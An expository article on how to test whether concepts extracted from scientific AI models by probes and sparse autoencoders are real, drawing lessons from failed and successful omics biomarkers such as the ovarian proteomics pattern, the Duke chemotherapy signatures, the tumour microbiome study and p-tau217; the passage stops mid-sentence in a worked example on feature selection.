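# How to tell whether concepts extracted from superhuman scientific models are real

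## What is an extracted concept, and what would make it real?

An extracted concept is a pattern that researchers read out of the internals of a trained AI model and state in human terms, such as "short DNA fragments signal disease". This is part of interpretability, the branch of machine learning that studies how neural networks arrive at their outputs. Much of the early work searched image-recognition networks for single units that respond to things a person can name. Researchers later studied language models, and in the last few years they have applied interpretability tools to models trained on proteins, genomes, tissue slides and medical scans. Some of these models predict things that no specialist can, so they may rely on regularities that nobody has yet written down. Goodfire, a company that builds interpretability tools, makes a hopeful case for this work in *On Optimism for Interpretability*.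 It calls many scientific models "narrowly superhuman" and expects that extracting insights from superhuman models will become one of the main ways people do science.

A narrowly superhuman model beats the best experts at one defined task and need not be capable elsewhere. AlphaGenome, a Google DeepMind model introduced in *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome* (2026), comes close to this in biology. It takes in a stretch of one million DNA letters and predicts thousands of laboratory measurements along it, such as how active a gene is. No geneticist can do this by eye, so it can only be compared with other programs. It matched or beat earlier models in 25 of 26 tests, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *AlphaGenome, an AI tool from Google, predicts the impact of variations* (2026). Doctors do look for pancreatic cancer on CT scans, so a Mayo Clinic model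 called REDMOD can be compared with them directly. On a set of scans originally read as normal, from patients who later developed the cancer, REDMOD flagged 73% and radiologists flagged 39%, BMJ Group reported. The standard example in games is AlphaZero, another Google DeepMind system, which learned chess purely by playing against itself and now plays better than any human.

AlphaGenome returns numbers and AlphaZero returns moves. Neither returns a reason, and concept extraction is an attempt to supply one.

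Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, define a concept as a unit of knowledge that is useful for a task, free of irrelevant detail, and can be passed from one agent to another. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) uses a much looser definition, under which a "machine concept" is any property that some function of the machine computes, even "neuron 1383 fires". Every network has endless concepts under the looser definition, so finding one is no achievement. People who ask whether an extracted concept is real must want more than that, and they want several different things.

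### How researchers read a model

Each layer of a neural network turns its input into a list of numbers, called activations, that nobody can read directly. The smallest version of ESM-2, a model trained on protein sequences, has six layers and computes 320 numbers per layer for every amino acid in a protein.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to test whether a known property can be read from them. To probe for tumour grade, for example, they run a few thousand slides of known grade through a tissue model, save the activations *h* from one layer, and fit weights *w* so that the score *w·h + c* separates high-grade slides from low-grade ones. If the score also separates slides not used in the fitting, the grade is "linearly decodable" at that layer. A failed probe is weaker evidence that the information is absent. *A Survey on the Linear Representation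 Hypothesis* (2026) points out that a linear probe can miss information that is encoded nonlinearly.

Probes need labelled examples, which makes them poor instruments for finding something nobody has labelled. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It rewrites the activations *x* as a weighted sum

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

where *b* is a constant, each *d* is a fixed direction in a large dictionary and each *f* measures how strongly that "feature" is active on the input. Training pushes two quantities down together: the error of the reconstruction, and the number of features active at once. Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, expanded ESM-2's 320 numbers into a dictionary of 10,240 features. The SAE in *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) turns 2,560 numbers into 16,384 features, of which exactly 64 are active for any amino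 acid. The dictionary is so much larger than the layer because networks seem to store more concepts than they have neurons, with several concepts sharing each neuron. The hope is that in the larger dictionary each feature is one concept.

The SAE yields a feature number and a list of inputs that activate the feature strongly. A person or a language model then looks at those inputs and writes a description, so the phrase that reaches a press release is a guess rather than an output of the SAE.

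Attribution scores how much each pixel, DNA letter or feature contributed to a single output, often as a heat map. The scores show a reader where to look, but often little more. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) observes that a radiologist needs to know whether a diagnosis rests on clinically relevant features. A map of active pixels does not show this.

### Five claims and a purple stain

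When a laboratory announces that its model has discovered something, the announcement can contain any of these claims:

1. The concept is encoded in the model.
2. The model uses the concept to produce its answers.
3. The concept holds in new data.
4. The concept reflects a mechanism in the world.
5. The concept is new to people.

They need different evidence, and an invented case shows that one can easily hold without the other. Pathologists dye tissue before examining it, usually with a purple and a pink stain. Imagine a model that learns from two hospitals' slides to predict which tumours will return within five years. An SAE finds a feature that is most active on deep purple slides, and the researchers announce that purple tissue is a sign of relapse. They have overlooked a difference between the hospitals. One is a referral centre that takes hard cases, so 70% of its patients relapse,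 and its laboratory happens to use a dye recipe that comes out purple. The other has ordinary cases, a 30% relapse rate and a pinker recipe.

The tint is certainly encoded. A probe would recover it almost perfectly.

To find out whether the model uses the tint, the researchers have to intervene by setting the purple feature to zero, running the rest of the network, and checking whether the predicted risks change. In the invented case they do, but in real cases they often don't. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines image models that count objects. Probes could read the count from certain activations in the last layer, but swapping those activations no longer changed the answer. Swapping activations in the middle layers did change it, even though probes recovered little from them. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*,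 describe the same mismatch in brains, where scientists can decode the category of object a person is looking at from many visual areas, but only some of those areas predict how the person will categorise it.

Next the researchers test the purple rule on slides they had held back. They measure its performance by AUROC, the chance that a random patient who relapsed scores higher than a random patient who did not, where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. If both hospitals supply equal numbers of patients, 70% of those who relapsed have purple slides, as do 30% of those who did not. The relapsing patient then scores higher in 49% of pairs (0.7 × 0.7) and ties in 42%. Counting ties as half gives an AUROC of 0.70, even though the rule measures no biology.

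A careful paper would add a confidence interval, which shows how much the figure might change with a different sample of patients. A 95% interval comes from a procedure that captures the true value in 95 of 100 repetitions. *Prediction of Mutations and Outcome in Gastrointestinal Stromal Tumors with Deep Learning* gives an AUROC of 0.84, with a 95% interval of 0.77 to 0.91, for predicting from slides whether a tumour has mutations that make it sensitive to a particular drug. Held-back slides also guard against overfitting, which happens when a model fits chance patterns in its training sample and does worse on new cases. The purple rule is not overfitted, because it works on any number of new patients from the same two hospitals. But at a third hospital, where every slide gets the same dye, its AUROC falls to 0.5.

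The hospital here is a confounder, a factor that is tied to both the measurement and the outcome and so produces or distorts an association between them. The tint is a batch effect, a difference between samples caused by when, where or how they were processed. Both are plausible. According to *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026), more than 140 institutions supplied tissue to The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large public archive, and each of its site codes stands for one institution paired with one cancer type, so a model that recognises the site can infer the diagnosis from that alone.

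Concepts that reflect real biology can also generalize poorly. One SAE feature from Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, is labeled "prophage", meaning viral DNA inserted in a bacterial genome. *LAMBDA* tested the feature on a new set of genomes and found that it activated cleanly over the prophages in some, while its activations in others were noise.

The purple rule fails outright on mechanism. Staining two slices of the same tumour with the two recipes changes the tint but not the patient's prognosis. Looking inside the model could not have revealed this because, as Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026) stress in *From Observation to Insight*, interpretability interprets the model and not the world. Hu and colleagues treat a mechanism found in a model as a source of hypotheses about the world, which need to be tested against other evidence.

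Agreement between models is weaker evidence that a concept is real when the models share training data. *Foundational values for foundation models* (2026) treats consistent explanations, especially across independent models, as a sign that the explanations reflect the cause of a disease. But if the diseased tissue in slides from two hospitals happened to be stained more purple, five models trained on those slides would all learn to rely on the color, even though the disease didn't cause it.

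In *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, Kendiukhov (2026) studied Geneformer, a model that passes the earlier tests but does poorly on this one. Geneformer learned from records of which genes are active in single cells. Its features matched known biological processes, and switching off one of 50 chosen features typically disturbed the genes named in that feature's label 2.36 times as much as other genes. So the features were encoded, and the model used them. Kendiukhov then tested the features against laboratory experiments that had turned down individual transcription factors, the proteins that switch other genes on and off. The features that responded matched the genes the factor is known to control for only 3 of 48 factors. The list of known targets is incomplete, which may account for part of the shortfall, but 3 in 48 is very low.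 Geneformer seems to have learned which genes tend to be active together but little about which genes control which.

A pattern without a mechanism can still be useful. Sailors are right to watch for a falling barometer, even though it doesn't cause the storm. But it is a mistake to treat the barometer as an explanation of the weather.

The remaining criterion is novelty. Purple tissue is not a sign of relapse, so no textbook lists it as one, and a literature search would confirm that the finding is new.

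### Known features and unknown ones

Schut and colleagues draw machine knowledge (M) and human knowledge (H) as two overlapping circles. The overlap, M∩H, is what both know, H−M is what only people know, and M−H is what only the machine knows. Discovery means bringing something from M−H into H, which they attempted by teaching AlphaZero's chess concepts to four grandmasters. The picture is helpful, but applying it to science requires caution because a network encodes its mistakes in the same numbers as its knowledge. In a tissue model, the part outside human knowledge contains whatever true biology pathologists have missed, but it also contains the purple stain. Bad ideas in chess can be detected because they lose games, and Schut and colleagues chose chess partly because the truth is much easier to check there than at the frontier of science or medicine.

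The obvious way to check a feature is to compare it with what people already know. Simon and Zou compared the features of ESM-2 with Swiss-Prot, a curated protein database, and found up to 2,548 features per layer that matched a known concept such as a binding site. At most 46 single neurons per layer did. When they scrambled the model's weights and repeated the comparison, the matches to biological concepts disappeared, though hundreds of features still tracked individual amino acids. This is good evidence that the method picks up something the model learned, but each matched feature corresponds to a concept that was already in a database.

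Swiss-Prot labels fewer than 20% of the features. Some of the others reflect gaps in the database. One ESM-2 feature marks a short motif called the Nudix box, and it was strongly active on a protein for which Swiss-Prot lists no such motif. This looked like an error until Simon and Zou found the motif recorded for that protein in a second database, InterPro. They could confirm the feature was right only because someone had already recorded the motif. Comparison with databases can't distinguish a feature whose meaning nobody has recorded from an artifact of the data or of the SAE.

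The central difficulty is that comparing features with known labels cannot confirm a new concept. A match supports a feature but also shows that it is not new, while a feature with no match may be a discovery or may be nothing. Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, hold that a genuine discovery requires both understanding the model's inner workings and mapping them onto existing knowledge of the field. That seems right, and it means that the most original concepts will be the hardest to confirm, because they have the least existing knowledge to map onto.

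One could try to judge unlabelled features by the labelled features they are active with. Between 41% and 55% of the features in Geneformer had no label, and Kendiukhov found that 95% to 98.5% of these were active together with labelled features, in groups with a recognisable biological theme. But each layer had only 6 to 12 groups, which together contained nearly every feature, so an unlabelled feature was almost certain to be in one. Kendiukhov concludes that most unlabelled features are probably not random noise, but that the evidence does not yet show they are "biologically meaningful".

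Another way is to skip the labels and test every feature against outcomes. In *Glyph*, Holland, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested 4,285 SAE features from models of CT scans, radiology reports and laboratory results against 141 later diagnoses, for a total of 604,185 tests. At the conventional threshold of one in twenty, about 30,000 associations would appear by chance alone, so they divided the threshold by the number of tests, which left 4,463 associations. They then retested these on other patients while holding the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported findings that are false, to 5%, and 74.3% held up at a second site. One of the strongest associations was between a feature for cirrhosis and later liver cancer, a link doctors already knew about.

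Corrections of this kind protect against chance findings but not against confounders, so Holland and colleagues also adjusted for the confounders they had measured. The purple stain, for example, would pass any significance threshold given enough patients from the two hospitals.

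## Why did so many omics biomarkers turn out to be false?

Molecular biologists began to encounter problems like the purple stain around 2000. New machines could measure thousands of genes, proteins or other molecules in a single sample, an approach known as omics. Researchers used them to look for biomarkers, measured characteristics that indicate a disease, a risk or a response to treatment. In a typical study, they took blood or tissue from two groups of patients, used a learning algorithm to find the combination of molecules that best distinguished the groups, and published that combination, which biologists call a signature. A signature resembles an extracted concept in that an algorithm finds it among more measurements than anyone can inspect, and people work out afterwards what it might mean.

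Very few of these findings reached patients. The best available figure is George Poste's rough estimate in *Bring on the Biomarkers* (2011) that about 150,000 papers had described thousands of claimed biomarkers, of which fewer than 100 had been validated for routine use. Diamandis (2012), in *The failure of protein cancer biomarkers to reach the clinic*, found that "very few, if any" new blood markers for cancer had entered the clinic in 30 years. Most of the useful ones date from the mid-1960s to the early 1980s. Kim, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Roadmap for Clinical Translation of Metabolic Biomarkers*, describe a similar result for more recent work on small molecules and fats in the blood, with thousands of candidates from the past two decades and only a small fraction in lasting clinical use.

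Diamandis sorts the failures into fraud, true discoveries that doctors have no use for, and artifacts. Fraud is rare, and Diamandis thinks the true discoveries are the largest group, so many failed biomarkers were not false. A literature search on the protein p53 and breast cancer prognosis returned 1,470 papers, most of which confirmed a link, yet doctors hardly use p53 because the prediction is weak and they would rather overtreat some patients than leave others untreated. The company that discovered B7-H4, a marker for ovarian cancer, decided not to sell it after an independent group confirmed that it worked but found it no better than an older marker, CA125.

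A real marker can be useless because the disease is rare. Suppose 1 woman in 2,500 has ovarian cancer, and 100,000 women take a test with 100% sensitivity (it catches every cancer) and 95% specificity (it clears 95 of every 100 women without cancer). The test finds all 40 cancers and raises about 5,000 false alarms, so fewer than 1 in 100 of the women it flags have the disease. Diamandis suggests that screening for ovarian cancer would need a specificity of at least 99.5%, and doubts that any blood marker will perform well enough.

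Other false biomarkers were artifacts, meaning that the association came from how people collected, measured or processed the samples. These cases are the most useful for understanding extracted concepts, because several had reported accuracies above 90% and passed what looked like a fair test.

### A blood test for ovarian cancer

In 2002 a team from two US government agencies reported a test for ovarian cancer with the same sensitivity and specificity as the example above. In *Use of proteomic patterns in serum to identify ovarian cancer*, Petricoin, Ardekani and colleagues analysed blood serum by mass spectrometry. A laser knocks proteins off a coated chip, an electric field sends them down a tube, and their travel time gives their mass relative to their charge. Each sample yields a spectrum of 15,154 readings. Without trying to identify the proteins, the team used a search algorithm to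 test sets of 5 to 20 readings, keep the sets that best separated cancer samples from normal ones, recombine them, and repeat this for 250 generations.

Petricoin and colleagues trained the algorithm on samples from 50 women with cancer and 50 without. They then tested the resulting pattern on 116 masked samples. It correctly identified all 50 cancers, including 18 at the earliest stage, and 63 of the 66 samples from women without cancer. They reported that 94% of the women flagged had cancer, but 43% of the women in the test set had cancer. They concluded that the results justified a trial of the test as a screening tool in the general population.

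The team also put its data on the web, along with data from two further experiments. Without these data, no one could have found out what had gone wrong. Baggerly, Morris and Coombes (2004), statisticians at the M.D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston, did so in *Reproducibility of SELDI-TOF protein patterns in serum*. They first looked at 16 women in the original study who had benign disease. The algorithm had seemed impressive because it placed all 16 in a category of their own, neither cancer nor normal. When the statisticians plotted all the spectra side by side, those 16 looked like spectra from a different type of chip, the one used in the second experiment. The laboratory had apparently changed its procedure partway through.

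The third experiment, with 162 cancers and 91 controls, gave even better results than the original. Baggerly and colleagues found that two readings alone separated the cancers from the controls perfectly. One was at a mass-to-charge value of 2.79, far below the mass of any amino acid, where the instrument records only noise. They called the difference there "pure instrument artifact". If cancers and controls differ in the noise, someone must have handled them differently, and that handling may also explain the differences in the rest of the spectrum.

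The patterns also didn't carry over from one experiment to another. The five readings that separated cancer from normal in the second experiment failed to do so in the third. The team had listed seven readings for the third experiment, and the best of them classified 238 of the 253 samples correctly but was no use in the second.

Petricoin's group objected that it had randomly mixed cases and controls on the chips, and that very light molecules might carry real biological information. In their reply, *Bias, Randomization, and Ovarian Proteomic Data* (2007), Baggerly, Coombes and Morris pointed out that by December 2004 the group's own website described the samples in the third experiment as not randomised. In a later experiment on a more precise instrument, the group had run all the controls before all the cancers, and a machine breakdown had mainly affected the later samples. The group answered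 that it had planned this order and had never claimed to randomise that experiment. Whether or not that is true, the order makes it impossible to separate the effect of cancer from the effect of being run later.

Another team appeared to replicate the result when 18 readings they chose in the second experiment perfectly separated cancer patients from healthy women in the third. Baggerly and colleagues showed that 18 readings picked at random did nearly as well, because the groups in the third experiment differed almost everywhere. For 13 of the 18 chosen readings, the group with the higher level in one experiment had the lower level in the other, so those readings could not reflect a protein marker for cancer. *Signal in noise*, a related re-analysis by the same statisticians, concluded that the method did no better than chance when properly applied.

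The error was confounding. The masked test could not have revealed it because the masked samples came from the same experiment as the training samples and had the same confounder, much as new patients from the same two hospitals would share the purple stain.

### Chemotherapy signatures at Duke

Researchers at Duke University wanted to predict which cancer drug would work for which patient. They started with the NCI-60, a panel of 60 human tumour cell lines whose responses to every common chemotherapy drug are public. For each drug, they took the most sensitive and most resistant lines, selected the genes whose activity differed most between them, and built a model, or signature, to classify a patient's tumour as sensitive or resistant. *Genomic signatures to guide the use of chemotherapeutics* (2006) reported that many of these signatures accurately predicted how patients responded. A follow-up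 in a European breast cancer trial reported an AUROC of 0.943 for its best drug, and suggested that choosing treatment by signature might have raised the response rate from 44% to 70%.

Doctors at M.D. Anderson wanted to use the method and asked their statisticians to examine it. The published descriptions lacked the detail needed to follow them, so the statisticians used the raw data and the printed figures to work out what the Duke team must have done. Baggerly and Coombes (2009), in *Deriving chemosensitivity from cell lines*, call this "forensic bioinformatics".

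For the drug doxorubicin, also called adriamycin, the Duke test set had 23 patients labelled sensitive and 99 labelled resistant. The study that supplied the data had 94 sensitive and 28 resistant, which suggested that the Duke labels were reversed. The training data confirmed this, since the "sensitive" group included a cell line whose name is short for "adriamycin resistant". Doctors following a signature with reversed labels would give the drug to the patients least likely to benefit from it. The test set also contained duplicates. Only 84 of its 122 samples were distinct, and one appeared four times, once labelled sensitive and three times labelled resistant. The Duke team issued a correction with a new list of 95 samples, but 15 of these were duplicates, and 6 of those 15 carried both labels.

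When Baggerly and Coombes plotted the activity of the genes listed in Duke's cisplatin signature, they saw no separation between sensitive and resistant cell lines. When they moved every entry down one row in the data table, the two groups separated clearly, and 41 of the 45 entries matched the software's own output. The Duke list had named the gene next to each correct one. *Reproducible Data Analysis With R in Laboratory Hematology* attributes this to a likely spreadsheet error, made by clicking and dragging, which leave no record for a reviewer to check.

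The four entries that still did not match were for DNA-repair genes, including ERCC1 and ERCC4. The Duke team had cited these genes as evidence that the signature made biological sense, because cisplatin damages DNA and tumours that repair the damage resist it. But the software never selected them, and two of the four entries referred to probes on a type of chip that the source experiment had not used. The biological explanation was sound but had nothing to do with the signature. The descriptions that people write for SAE features can likewise be scientifically sound but unrelated to the features.

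For the follow-up study, Baggerly and Coombes reconstructed the predictions for cyclophosphamide as closely as they could and got an AUROC of 0.348, which is worse than guessing, instead of the reported 0.943. Cyclophosphamide was also an odd choice because it does nothing to cells in a dish until it is converted into its active form, which happens in the body, so no cell line can be sensitive or resistant to it. The laboratory had also run the trial samples from the two treatment groups on different dates, so nobody could separate the effect of treatment from the effect of date. *Biasogram* describes the same fault in another chemotherapy predictor, built on 83 ovarian tumours. A journal retracted the paper on that predictor in 2012.

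The idea apparently would not have worked even without the mistakes. In *Genomic signatures based on the NCI60 cell lines*, the M.D. Anderson group applied a reasonable version of the published method and failed to predict patients' responses. The drug responses of the supposedly sensitive and resistant cell lines overlapped.

By then, clinical trials were using the signatures to choose patients' treatments. The Institute of Medicine's *Evolution of Translational Omics* (2012), the official report that followed, lists three. By July 2010 they had enrolled 127 patients: 56 of a planned 270 in a breast cancer trial, and 47 of 80 and 24 of 117 in two lung cancer trials. Duke suspended the breast cancer trial in October 2009, restarted it in February 2010 and suspended it again that July. The last trial ended in February 2011, a month after the 2006 paper was retracted.

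The US Office of Research Integrity later found research misconduct in the case, so it belongs partly under fraud in Diamandis's scheme. But reversed labels and shifted rows look the same whether they are accidental or deliberate, so intent made no difference to finding the errors. Baggerly and Coombes suspect that such accidents are common in large datasets. A doctor would soon notice if a single marker pointed the wrong way, but nobody has an intuition about which way a 50-gene score should point.

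### Two blood panels for Alzheimer's disease

Some biomarkers fail without anyone being at fault. In *Classification and Prediction of Clinical Alzheimer's Diagnosis Based on Plasma Signaling Proteins*, Ray and colleagues (2007) measured 120 proteins that cells use to communicate, in 259 stored blood samples. A panel of 18 proteins distinguished Alzheimer's patients from controls in masked samples with close to 90% accuracy. It also appeared to identify people with mild memory problems who would develop the disease two to six years later.

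In *Evaluation of a Previously Suggested Plasma Biomarker Panel to Identify Alzheimer's Disease*, Björkqvist and colleagues (2012) measured the same 18 proteins in 142 people with Alzheimer's, 88 people with other dementias and 174 controls. Only three differed between patients and controls. The whole panel reached an AUROC of 0.63 and could not distinguish Alzheimer's from other dementias.

A panel of ten blood lipids had a similar history. In *Plasma Phospholipids Identify Antecedent Memory Impairment in Older Adults*, Mapstone and colleagues (2014) followed 525 people aged 70 or over and reported that the lipids predicted, with over 90% accuracy, who would develop memory impairment or Alzheimer's within two to three years. But only 28 participants went from normal memory to impairment during the study, and the validation group contained 10 of them. A test that catches 9 out of 10 such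 people has an estimated sensitivity of 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 55% to nearly 100%.

Casanova and colleagues (2016) tested the ten lipids in two other long-running studies of ageing, one in Baltimore and one in Reykjavik (*Blood Metabolite Markers of Preclinical Alzheimer's Disease in Two Longitudinally Followed Cohorts of Older Individuals*). The AUROC was 0.64 in Baltimore and 0.40 in Reykjavik, worse than the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

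Overfitting is the most likely cause of both failures, since both teams chose a few molecules out of many using a modest number of patients. Nobody has traced either failure to a single mistake like a shifted row. Sung, Wang and colleagues (2012), in *Molecular signatures from omics data*, describe overfitting as a general weakness of the field and warn that selecting molecules on all the samples before splitting off a test set can yield perfect scores even from random labels. According to Kim and colleagues, recent meals, the time of day, stress and medication can also change the blood levels of molecules like lipids as much as a disease does, and so can a delay in processing the sample or an extra round of freezing and thawing. Two studies that handle blood differently may therefore disagree even if the lipids do carry some information about the brain.

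### Microbes in tumours

The largest of these failures also used the most sophisticated machine learning. In 2020 Poore and colleagues searched 17,625 samples in The Cancer Genome Atlas for microbial DNA and reported that almost every type of cancer has its own community of microbes, with a distinctive signature in 32 of 33 types. Most of their models were between 95% and 100% accurate, and some worked on blood alone, which raised hopes of a general blood test for cancer.

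Some of the microbes the models relied on were known only from oceans, plants or extreme environments, which prompted another group to re-examine the data. Gihawi, Ge and colleagues (2023), in *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings*, found two separate errors, each of which they consider fatal.

One error was in how the microbes were counted. A sequencing machine produces millions of short fragments of DNA sequence, called reads, and nearly all the reads from a tumour are human. Poore's team discarded the reads that earlier software had matched to the human genome and compared the rest with a database of microbes. But the software had missed an average of 1.4 to 3.3 million human reads per sample in the three cancer types that the critics checked. The database did not include the human genome, and many of its draft microbial genomes contained stretches of human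 DNA mislabelled as bacterial, so the remaining human reads were misidentified as bacterial. In bladder cancer, Poore's team counted 560,000 *Streptococcus* reads per sample, whereas the critics counted 36.

Gihawi and colleagues checked this explanation on one tumour. When they compared its reads with *Streptococcus* genomes alone, they got 1,434,287 matches, 98.1% of which also matched human DNA. When they added the human genome to the database, the *Streptococcus* matches fell to 10,792.

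The other error is more relevant to extracted concepts, because it came from a step meant to make the data more trustworthy. Poore's team wanted to remove the archive's batch effects and therefore normalised the counts, which means that it adjusted them to put all samples on a common scale. A virus called *Hepandensovirus* shows how such an adjustment can write the diagnosis into the data:

1. The raw data contain almost nothing. Of the 17,625 samples, 17,624 have no reads from the virus and one has two reads. All 79 samples of adrenocortical carcinoma, a rare cancer of the adrenal gland, have none.
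2. The first stage of the normalisation, a method called voom, takes logarithms. Zero has no logarithm, so voom adds half a read to each count and then divides by the sample's total. In a sample with one million reads in total, a count of zero becomes −1. In a sample with four million, it becomes −3. The zeros now differ from one another.
3. The next stage estimates how much each batch departs from the others and shifts the samples to compensate, while preserving differences that the analyst has marked as biological. Samples with a similar history get similar shifts. If most samples of one cancer share a history, their zeros can end up close together and apart from everyone else's.
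4. After normalisation, 71 of the 79 adrenal cancers have the value 3.078874655. Only 77 of all the other samples have a value that low or lower.
5. A classifier now needs a single rule, "flag anything at or below 3.078874655", to find 90% of the adrenal cancers with hardly any false alarms.

Steps 2 and 3 describe how such methods generally work, so they are a plausible but unconfirmed account of how the labels got into the data. Gihawi and colleagues could see from the raw counts and normalised values that the labels had entered somewhere in between, but they could not tell exactly where. They suspect the supervised stage, which takes information about the samples as an input. Whatever the route, *Hepandensovirus* was the most heavily weighted feature in one of the published models for adrenal cancer, although no adrenal tumour contained a trace of it.

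To see how far the problem went, Gihawi and colleagues built what amounts to a null model, a comparison known to contain no real signal. They selected microbes and samples for which every raw count was zero, so no method could have learned anything from the raw data. They then replaced the zeros with the normalised values that Poore's team had computed for the same entries, and retrained the classifiers with that team's code. The resulting dataset covered 66 microbes in 12,803 tumours. Across 32 cancer types, the median sensitivity was 0.94 and the median specificity was 0.90. For 14 of the 32 types, the retrained classifiers did as well as the published ones or better.

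*Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation*, published by the original team in 2024, defended the findings and cited an independent, carefully decontaminated set of samples that had supported the differences between cancers. This evidence bears on whether tumours have characteristic microbes, and some microbes certainly do matter in cancer, such as *Helicobacter pylori*, which causes stomach cancer. But it does not support the published accuracies, because the test on empty data shows that the normalised values would have produced similar accuracies without any microbes.

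*Nature* retracted the paper in 2024, but by then other studies had built on its data. *Comprehensive analysis of microbial content in whole-genome sequencing samples* recounted the microbes in 5,734 samples and again found that many of the old counts were more than 1,000 times too high. It lists at least a dozen studies that had downloaded the faulty data. One of them, on prognosis and drug response, was retracted in 2025, according to *Interkingdom microbiome physiology in colorectal cancer*. Several of these studies would have looked like independent support to anyone who counted papers without checking where the data came from.

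### A marker that held up

Some omics signatures survived. MammaPrint, a 70-gene test that helps decide whether a woman with early breast cancer needs chemotherapy, succeeded on independent groups of patients, as Sung and colleagues note. In *Multi-omics strategies for biomarker discovery and application in personalized oncology*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) list it among the few gene signatures backed by a large clinical trial. Its designers chose the genes only because they correlated with the spread of the cancer. Like the sailors' barometer, such a signature can be useful and still explain little, since sets of randomly chosen genes can also predict survival in breast cancer.

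The blood marker p-tau217 is a closer comparison to the failed Alzheimer's panels. Pathologists define Alzheimer's disease by two deposits in the brain: plaques of the protein amyloid and tangles of the protein tau. P-tau217 is tau with a phosphate group attached at position 217, and its level rises as amyloid builds up. Researchers had found it in the fluid around the brain and spine before they looked for it in blood. They were testing one molecule for a stated reason, whereas Ray's team had searched through 120.

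*Discriminative Accuracy of Plasma Phospho-tau217 for Alzheimer Disease vs Other Neurodegenerative Disorders* (Palmqvist et al., 2020) reports a study of 1,402 people in three groups: brain donors in Arizona, patients and volunteers in Sweden, and a large Colombian family with an inherited form of the disease. Among 81 brain donors, p-tau217 in blood taken before death separated those whose brains showed Alzheimer's from the rest with an AUROC of 0.89. In the Swedish group, it separated Alzheimer's dementia from other brain diseases with an AUROC of 0.96.

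Later work tested the marker under conditions closer to an ordinary clinic. *Plasma Phospho-tau217 for Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis in Primary and Secondary Care Using a Fully Automated Platform* (2025) evaluated it in 1,767 people with cognitive symptoms in Sweden, Italy and Spain, using cut-offs fixed in advance. The test agreed with established measures of amyloid in 89% to 91% of patients at specialist clinics and 85% of those in primary care. In May 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration cleared the first blood test to help diagnose Alzheimer's, which measures the ratio of p-tau217 to a form of amyloid. In the 499-patient study behind that decision, brain scans or spinal fluid tests confirmed amyloid in 91.7% of those who tested positive and ruled it out in 97.3% of those who tested negative. Just under a fifth of the patients got an unclear result. The clearance is for people aged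 55 and over with symptoms, not for screening healthy people, some of whom have plaques but will never develop dementia.

It helped that tau's role in Alzheimer's was known decades before anyone measured p-tau217 in blood, so the wrong levels could have counted against the marker. The Duke signature also had a mechanism, in the DNA-repair genes, but the Duke team brought it in after the analysis to explain a result. Researchers also compared p-tau217 with brain scans, spinal fluid and autopsies, whereas the 18-protein panel had to match doctors' diagnoses, which are often mistaken in Alzheimer's.

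It also mattered that p-tau217 is a single, identified molecule. Baggerly and colleagues had complained in 2004 that nobody could verify the ovarian pattern with another technology, because it was a set of positions on one instrument's scale rather than a list of proteins. Several laboratories and companies have since built their own tests for p-tau217, using different antibodies and machines, and could find out within months whether they were all measuring the same thing.

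## What can a held-out test show, and what can it not?

Held-out validation tests a fixed rule on data that played no part in building it. Most of the failed markers, including the ovarian pattern and the 18-protein Alzheimer's panel, had passed such a test on samples that their discoverers kept back. How strongly a pass supports a rule depends on how the test data differ from the training data, and on whether the test data really played no part in building the rule.

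### Levels of independence

The most common test is cross-validation. Researchers divide their patients into, say, ten groups, build the rule on nine, test it on the tenth, and repeat until each group has been the test group once. In a random split, they set aside one portion of the patients at the start and test the finished rule on it once. Both methods draw the test patients from the same pool as the training patients, so Sung and colleagues do not count a random split as independent, even if nobody touches the reserved portion until the end. They require separately collected samples and give more weight to success at several institutions than at one.

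| Test data | Errors the test can expose | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-validation within one set of patients | Weights that fit chance patterns | Choices the team made after seeing all the patients |
| A random split, used once | Any later choice that fits chance patterns | Faults that run through the whole data set |
| Later patients at the same site | Dependence on one batch of chemicals, one machine setting or one period | Habits of the site that stay the same |
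| A new site | Dependence on local equipment, procedures or types of patient | Adjustments to the rule after a look at the new data |
| A new site, with a locked model that other people run | Late adjustments, and mistakes in the original team's code or spreadsheets | Confounders that all the sites share |

The purple stain would pass the first three tests, unless one of the laboratories changed its dye, but it would fail the fourth. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, cite a study with a similar result. Models trained to detect pneumonia in medical images from one hospital did not generalize to another, because the two hospitals produced their images in slightly different ways.

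A locked model is a rule whose features, weights and cut-offs are fixed before anyone examines the test data. The ovarian test was never locked, because its discoverers had no single rule for anyone else to try. Who runs the test also matters, because a team that checks its own work can repeat its mistakes, such as Duke's shifted rows.

Test data can also be less separate from the training data than they look. Kapoor and Narayanan describe a study that predicted gene mutations from tissue slides and had different slides from the same patients in its training and test sets. The model was claimed to work on new patients, but it had been tested partly on patients from its training set. The same problem arises with proteins, because members of a protein family resemble one another. If a random split puts members of the same family in both sets, a model can do well on the test by recognising the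 family.

### How pure noise can score 95%

The most common way to spoil a held-out test is to choose the features before splitting the data. A worked example shows how much this can distort the results.

Suppose 50 patients, 25 of whom relapsed, each have 10,000 features that are random numbers. No rule based on these features can predict relapse in new patients better than a coin toss. A researcher who doesn't know this keeps the ten features that differ most between the two groups. About ten of the 10,000 will pass a significance threshold of one in a thousand by luck, and the two groups will differ on these by about 1.1 standard deviations on average. One such feature would classify about 70% of the 50 patients correctly.

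The researcher then adds the ten features together, reversing the sign of any that run the other way. The differences add up tenfold, while the random scatter partly cancels and grows only by the square root of ten, about 3.2. The gap between the groups is now

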